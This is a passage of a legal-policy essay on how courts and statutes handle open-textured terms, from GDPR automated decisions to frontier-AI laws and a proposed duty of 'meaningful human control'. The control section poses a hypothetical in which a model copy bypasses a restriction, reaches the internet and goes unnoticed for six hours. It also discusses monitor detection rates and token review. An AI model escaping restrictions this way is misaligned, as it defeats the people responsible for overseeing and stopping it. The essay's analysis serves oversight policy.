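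Rulings on automated decisions are also rare. In May 2022 Sebastião Barros Vale and Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, published a survey of how European courts and regulators handled automated decision-making under the GDPR. They found just over 70 cases. Only 19 were court rulings, an average of fewer than five a year since the GDPR began to apply. The 70 or so cases included guidance and opinions, as well as cases in which Article 22 did not apply. By then the law firm CMS had recorded about a thousand GDPR fines for breaches of all kinds.

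Companies may not be complying even when few people complain, because a person who receives a refusal signed by a clerk may never suspect that software made the decision.

### Disputes that leave no ruling

Even when people complain, most disputes end without a judgment. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that parties tend to settle when they agree on who would win, so judges mostly see the uncertain cases. That would help develop open-textured terms, because rulings would concentrate where the meaning is least clear. But the argument works best when both sides have similar information and equal stakes. A refused applicant wants one loan, while the lender worries about a precedent that would affect 44,000 refusals a year.

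Dobbin explains that Edelman found employers using this difference by quickly settling cases that might set precedents in favour of workers and fighting those that might set precedents in their own favour. Suppose 20 applicants sue a lender over its clerk's reviews. In ten cases the lender has no evidence that the clerk did anything, and in the other ten it has good notes. It settles nine of the first ten and two of the second ten, which leaves nine cases for the courts. If judges follow the evidence, the lender wins eight of the nine. Anyone reading the judgments would think its reviews were nearly always adequate, although half of them were not.

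This also weakens Edelman's own evidence. If employers with poor procedures increasingly settled, a growing share of published opinions would involve employers with good procedures, and judges would have had better reasons to rule for them. Her team's finding that courts deferred despite discriminatory actions suggests that selection does not explain the whole trend, but a sample of opinions cannot show how much of it selection does explain.

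In Europe, campaigning organisations such as those behind the Uber and SyRI cases often want a precedent more than a payment, so a company cannot easily pay them to drop a case. But they also choose their cases, and they have good reason to challenge a shocking system rather than a borderline one. The 2026 fine against Uber, for example, gave no guidance on borderline reviews.

Which harms people notice also determines which systems reach court. A driver knows that the app has locked them out, and a borrower knows that the bank has refused the loan. A jobseeker whom software ranked 400th out of 500 may assume that a better candidate got the job. Review by the lender's clerk, who now reads each file but rarely disagrees with the software, is even less likely to lead to a lawsuit. The applicant receives a signed letter giving two sensible sentences of reasons, and only someone who could compare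 hundreds of such letters would have reason to doubt them. A data protection authority can demand the lender's files without waiting for a complaint.

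## Writing alignment goals into law

Alignment means making AI systems act as their developers, users or society intend. These groups may want different things. An AI agent that obeys a lender's instruction to mark down applicants from certain postcodes does what its user intends, but discrimination law may forbid it. Statutes rarely use the word "alignment" and instead impose duties about systemic or catastrophic risk and human control, mostly on developers of the most capable "frontier" models.

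### The terms and their legal status

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risk". The definition includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole" that can spread widely. The phrase "alignment with human intent" appears only in recital 110, which imposes no duty. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 treats loss of control as a systemic risk and describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The legal research institute LawAI notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that neither the code nor the Commission's guidelines bind companies or courts, though together they are the most authoritative reading of the Act short of a court judgment. The Working Party's guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR had much the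 same standing before the SCHUFA judgment.

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act originally used the term "critical harm" and a threshold of 100 people, but amendments brought it close to the Californian text.

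The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, adopts nearly the same definition and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The House referred it to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a rival draft bill in Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Evaluators would have to report an "imminent enumerated risk", a term quoted from the draft in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

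On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. One guardrail in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) begins "AI does what we want", which is close to a definition of alignment. The document is not a draft law, and in the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham describes the day as the start of "a new conversation about AI".

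| Instrument | Wording | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "systemic risk" | Binding; duties have applied since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | "catastrophic risk" | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Close to California's, as amended | Signed; due to apply from January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | "imminent catastrophic risk" | Bill before the House |
| Anthropic's draft | "imminent enumerated risk" | Discussion draft, under revision |
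| British call | "humans must always retain control over AI systems" | Political statement |

The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are exact, but the words around them leave a lot open to interpretation. Suppose an AI agent defrauds 1,000 companies of $2 million each. A court would have to decide whether the $2 billion in damage came from a single incident or 1,000 separate ones. Courts have had the same difficulty with platforms that make many small decisions about one driver.

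One branch of the American definitions covers a model that carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime only if it acts with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention", in the FRONTIER Act's words. SB 53 has a similar phrase. A developer could therefore argue that an attack falls outside this branch because an engineer approved the agent's plan. The lender in the earlier example uses its clerk in the same way to stay outside Article 22.

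"Imminent" is no clearer, because the FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present even if the disaster would not happen for years. On that reading, "imminent" adds almost nothing, and the Secretary could suspend any model that currently poses a catastrophic risk. A developer would reply that Congress must have meant a disaster that is near.

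The bill's most open-textured term is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", the standard that licensed evaluators would apply to the largest developers. A developer would meet it if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Two evaluators could agree that a model will bring benefits worth $30 billion and that the worst disaster would cost $1 trillion, yet reach opposite results, because there is no record of past disasters to show how likely one is. An evaluator who puts the chance at 1 per cent would expect a loss of $10 billion and pass the model, while one who puts it at 5 per cent would expect a loss of $50 billion and fail it.

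### What courts have decided so far

No reported judgment appears to interpret "systemic risk" in the AI Act or "catastrophic risk" in the state laws, but courts have interpreted some of the same words in other laws. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about contaminated land, the US Supreme Court read "imminent" in a waste statute as requiring a threat that exists now, even if people feel its effects later. The Secretary of Commerce could cite that reading to defend an early suspension.

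In November 2025 the EU's General Court rejected Amazon's challenge to its classification under the Digital Services Act. That law places extra duties on platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU because of the systemic risks they may create. The court accepted that legislators could use size as a sign of risk, so it had little need to define "systemic". The AI Act similarly presumes that a model is capable enough to warrant extra duties under that Act if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Judges may accept this presumption just as readily and again leave "systemic" undefined.

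The best-known lawsuit about an alignment goal is *Musk v. OpenAI*. OpenAI began as a charity to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people across most tasks) benefits all of humanity. Elon Musk, one of its founders, claimed that it had betrayed this mission by turning to profit. In March 2025 a judge refused to stop the company's restructuring before trial. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the court never had to decide what benefiting humanity requires. A ruling in his favour might not have settled that question either, because the dispute was mainly about what the founders had promised and who should own the company, not how a model should behave.

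The attorneys general of Delaware and California came closer to giving the mission a practical meaning. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring if, among other conditions, its directors put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests on safety questions. An outsider can check whether the directors followed that procedure, but the directors still judge for themselves what is best for humanity.

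Another dispute may lead to a ruling on who decides how a model can be used. On 26 March 2026 Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction against the US Department of Defense, which had designated the company a supply chain risk. One question behind the dispute, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, is what a contract allows when it permits "any lawful use" of a model.

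### Where the comparison with data protection fails

OQ and CK obtained the leading rulings on credit scores because each had a right to complain and knew that a company had turned her down. People who might be harmed in a catastrophe caused by a model get no such notice. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can seek penalties from developers for breaching their safety duties, and only the European Commission enforces the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Courts would mostly see cases in which a developer challenges a decision, so judges would not hear about models that a regulator wrongly left alone.

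People could sue after a disaster, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a draft bill that would make such claims easier. But the FRONTIER Act would protect its licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Courts would therefore rarely rule on whether an evaluator had interpreted "acceptable" sensibly.

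The small number of developers also affects Kaplow's cost comparison. At 40 models a year, a detailed rule that costs $10 million more to write than a standard and saves $50,000 per use would take five years to pay for itself. A standard therefore looks attractive on cost alone, but courts might not decide what it requires until after the disaster that the law was supposed to prevent.

#### Harm before a ruling

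Even after a wait as long as OQ's 62 months for the Court of Justice, a credit agency can recalculate a score and a court can award damages. But if a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make it work), no order can retrieve every copy. Legislators therefore have to decide whether an authority may stop a model first and justify the decision afterwards.

The FRONTIER Act would allow this. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington.

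Under Anthropic's draft bill, a court would hear the arguments before a model is blocked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that nothing tells the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking the model. This omission may matter less than Calvin fears, because a court cannot find an imminent risk without looking at that harm, but it could still change the outcome of a close case.

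Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft as a balance. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, and that courts can act quickly in an emergency, as they do over dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a mistake about a frontier model may be permanent. He adds that the workplace safety law lets a judge issue a temporary order before the employer receives notice, so Cimino's comparison supports a faster procedure than the draft's. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, was broader than the draft. It calls for power to block models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" and does not, in that sentence, require the harm to be imminent.

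Stopping first can be worthwhile even when a disaster is unlikely. Suppose a 45-day suspension costs $5 billion and an evaluator sees a 1 per cent chance of a $1 trillion disaster during that time. The expected loss from waiting is $10 billion, twice the cost of the suspension. A judge could reach the same result under an ordinary standard of proof by asking whether a material *risk* more likely than not exists. If the question were instead whether the *disaster* is more likely than not, the judge would almost never block anything. The calculation assumes an honest evaluator with a sound estimate, and an official who wanted to punish a company could invent the 1 per cent.

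#### Facts that nobody has

Developers hold most of the evidence about their models. CFO Dive reports that after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed security breaches caused by their own models, Trahan called for congressional hearings, saying "We can't run AI safety on the honor system". A court or regulator can demand the records and count missing ones against the company, as in the cases on secret algorithms.

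But the developer may not know the answer either, whereas a lender can read its three-term formula and find the postcode rule. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter to the Prime Minister in which Britain's AI Security Institute said there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The effect of a statute that simply required models to be aligned would therefore depend almost entirely on who bore the burden of proof. If developers had to prove alignment, none could, and the law would amount to a ban. If the regulator had to prove misalignment before anything went wrong, it would usually fail, and the law would have little effect.

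Legislators have so far avoided this problem by requiring procedures. SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it or face penalties. Anthropic supported the bill and noted that these requirements would formalise what it and other companies already did. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws up to June 2026 by the American think tank CSIS, finds that modest state bills mirroring industry practice have passed while more demanding ones have failed.

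A court can enforce a company's duty to follow its own framework by comparing the framework with what the company did. But the companies Edelman described shaped a law gradually, through their procedures after it passed, while here they write the standard themselves. A court can check whether a developer kept a promise to pause training if a model passes a named test. If the developer promises only "appropriate" monitoring, the court must still interpret an open-textured term, now in the developer's document instead of the statute.

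### Building legal duties into models

Some researchers want models themselves to apply the law. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even when the people they work for tell them to. Earlier scholars had imagined programmers translating a few statutes into code. The paper points out that models can now read statutes as written, and proposes placing legal duties directly on the agents. LawAI, which published the research, has since held a workshop to develop the idea.

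Suppose the lender replaces some of its staff with such an agent. If a manager tells it to invent payslip reviews, the agent can recognise the forgery and refuse. If the manager tells it to draft reasons for a clerk who reads each file but rarely disagrees with the software, whether it should refuse depends on whether the clerk's review is meaningful, and European courts have not settled that question. The agent will be of little use if it refuses every doubtful instruction, but obeying everything short of a clear crime will help its user exploit the legal uncertainty.

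A good employee who is unsure what the law requires asks a lawyer. An agent could do the same, and could be more cautious when an action is hard to reverse. It would then follow the law where its meaning is settled and leave unclear cases to people. This would help modestly with credit decisions, but considerably when someone tells an agent to break into a hospital's computers.

Another objection is that obeying the law is not enough. Much harmful conduct is lawful, particularly where legislators have not foreseen it, and some governments pass cruel laws. Limiting the duty to core constitutional and criminal law partly answers this, because those rules are more widely shared. But a cruel government can also rewrite its criminal code. The proposal works better as a minimum than as a definition of alignment. It also depends on the missing methods that worry the AI Security Institute, since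 a developer that can't ensure a model follows instructions can't ensure it follows statutes.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), by Noam Kolt and colleagues, proposes that models follow the law, that methods of legal interpretation guide how they reason, and that legal concepts help structure their relationships with people. One source of such concepts is the law of agency, which has long dealt with people who act for others but may serve themselves instead.

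Developers already give their models written principles, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A model has to interpret and apply words like "harmful" and "reasonable" in these documents millions of times a day. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Luxi He and colleagues observe that courts limit ambiguity with published reasons and appeals, while model training has no equivalent. They tested two substitutes on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations, using a panel of language models to stand in for reasonable interpreters. One rewrites a principle when interpreters disagree about it, as an agency might amend a regulation. The other gives interpreters instructions on how to read a principle, much like the canons that guide judges. Both made the panel agree more often.

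For example, suppose a user asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, and the principle forbids "harmful information". If half the panel would answer and half would refuse, two interpreters picked at random agree 50 per cent of the time. Suppose the developer then adds that safety warnings are allowed unless the user shows an intention to hurt someone, and 90 per cent of the panel would now answer. Agreement rises to 82 per cent (0.9² + 0.1²).

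Models can agree on a wrong interpretation. A principle that told them to refuse everything would produce perfect agreement, and models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. Still, a principle with stable effects is easier for a developer to correct. Waismann's distinction between vagueness and open texture suggests a deeper limit. Testing 5,000 scenarios can reduce vagueness in those scenarios and similar ones, but open texture concerns cases nobody thought to include.

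### Drafting a duty of human control

Suppose a statute provides that "the developer shall keep the model under meaningful human control". A developer uses 10,000 copies of its model to write and run software, which together take two million actions a day. Ten engineers working eight-hour days would have 0.14 seconds to review each action, so a monitoring program selects 500 actions a day and each engineer reviews 50, spending almost ten minutes on each. One night a copy bypasses a restriction and reaches the internet. An engineer notices six hours later and shuts it down, and the regulator sues.

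The developer would say it had control throughout, because its staff could stop the model and did. The regulator would answer that nobody controls something they don't know about. The two sides would also dispute what "the model" means, since 9,999 copies behaved as intended. To show that its control was "meaningful", the developer would present its protocols, its training records and 500 carefully reasoned reviews. The regulator would ask what influence the engineers had over the other 1,999,500 actions.

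With no case law on the phrase, a judge would probably borrow the factors of authority, competence, information and records from rulings on automated decision-making. The developer does well on all of them. The statute doesn't say who has the burden of proof. If the regulator had it, it would struggle to show that better supervision would have found the escape sooner, and would probably lose. If the developer had it, it would have to show that six hours without supervision was compatible with control, and might lose. By the time the appeals ended, the developer would have retired the model, and other companies would know only how a court judged one incident.

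A more useful provision must set a requirement that people can test. The redraft below covers only control, not alignment itself, and its numbers are placeholders.

1. **Purpose.** This section exists so that people can notice when a covered model acts against the law or its developer's instructions, and can stop it before it causes serious harm. Courts and the authority shall interpret every term in the light of that purpose.
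2. **Evidence.** Before it releases a covered model, or uses one internally outside an isolated test environment, the developer shall submit tests by an evaluator whom the authority has chosen. Working at their normal pace, the developer's staff must find at least 95 per cent of the harmful actions that the evaluator has hidden among ordinary ones. They must also stop every running copy within ten minutes.
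3. **Burden of proof.** The developer must show that it meets these requirements and that the tests reflect the planned use. Any remaining doubt counts against it.
4. **Prior ruling.** The authority shall approve, restrict or refuse the use within 30 days and publish its reasons. The developer may appeal to a specialised court, which shall decide within 60 days. The model stays in the test environment until the authority or the court approves its use.
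5. **Updating.** The authority shall review the tests, the numbers and the definition of a covered model every six months, and may tighten or relax them. A developer that gives a model significant new tools or permissions needs a new ruling.

Several of these elements have precedents. In comments on a Californian policy report, LawAI recommends purpose clauses, periodic reviews and a designated body with the expertise to update the rules. The FRONTIER Act would require yearly reviews of its regulations. Hashim, by contrast, criticises Anthropic's draft for never letting the Commerce Department set standards. The redraft is stricter on the burden of proof and timing than the FRONTIER Act, which would make the Secretary justify a suspension and would not require approval before release.

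#### Token review

An engineer who merely countersigns the monitoring program's results will miss any hidden actions the program missed, so token review should fail the test. The developer might put its best people on duty for the test, but the evaluator can prevent this by hiding actions at unannounced times during ordinary work.

The number of hidden actions affects how precisely the authority can estimate the staff's detection rate. If staff find 95 out of 100, their true rate could plausibly be as low as 89 per cent. If they find all of 300, the authority can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is at least 99 per cent. Even a 99 per cent rate may not be enough, because staff would have only a 37 per cent chance of catching 100 harmful actions in a row. The authority would therefore also need evidence of how often the model attempts such actions.

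#### Narrow definitions

New York's employers could escape an audit by changing a weight in a formula, and a developer would look for a similar way to avoid the definition of "covered model". The FRONTIER Act covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it lets officials raise that number but not lower it. If developers learn to achieve the same capabilities with half the computing power each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today will need a quarter of that in two years, and it will be just as dangerous but outside the law. The redraft lets the authority move the threshold in either direction. LawAI also recommends pairing computing thresholds with tests of what a model can do, which would catch a small but dangerous model.

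Covering internal use also prevents a developer from avoiding the law by never releasing its strongest model. A company might still split a system into several smaller models or describe a release as a trial. The purpose clause would help a court reject such workarounds, as the Court of Justice did when SCHUFA argued that its score was only preparation for a decision. However, the clause would create some uncertainty for honest developers near the boundary.

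#### Delay

The ruling and appeal take at most 90 days if everyone keeps to the timetable. The redraft also gives the developer a reason to submit good evidence early, because it earns nothing from the model until it has an answer. A lender, by contrast, can gain from delay because it can keep refusing applicants while a case about its clerk goes through the courts.

The draft, however, has no rule for what happens when the authority misses its deadline. Treating silence as approval would let dangerous models through when the authority is understaffed, while treating it as refusal would let the authority block a company without ever giving reasons, the kind of abuse that Cimino fears. The least bad answer is probably to treat silence as refusal but give the company a right to a court order that forces a decision within a week. This still assumes that the authority can hire people who understand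 the models, and that ministers do not interfere with their work.

The tests also have a limit that better drafting cannot remove, because they only measure whether people can catch harmful actions that an evaluator has imagined. A more capable model may find ways of causing harm that the evaluator did not think of, and staff who caught every hidden action in the tests could miss them.
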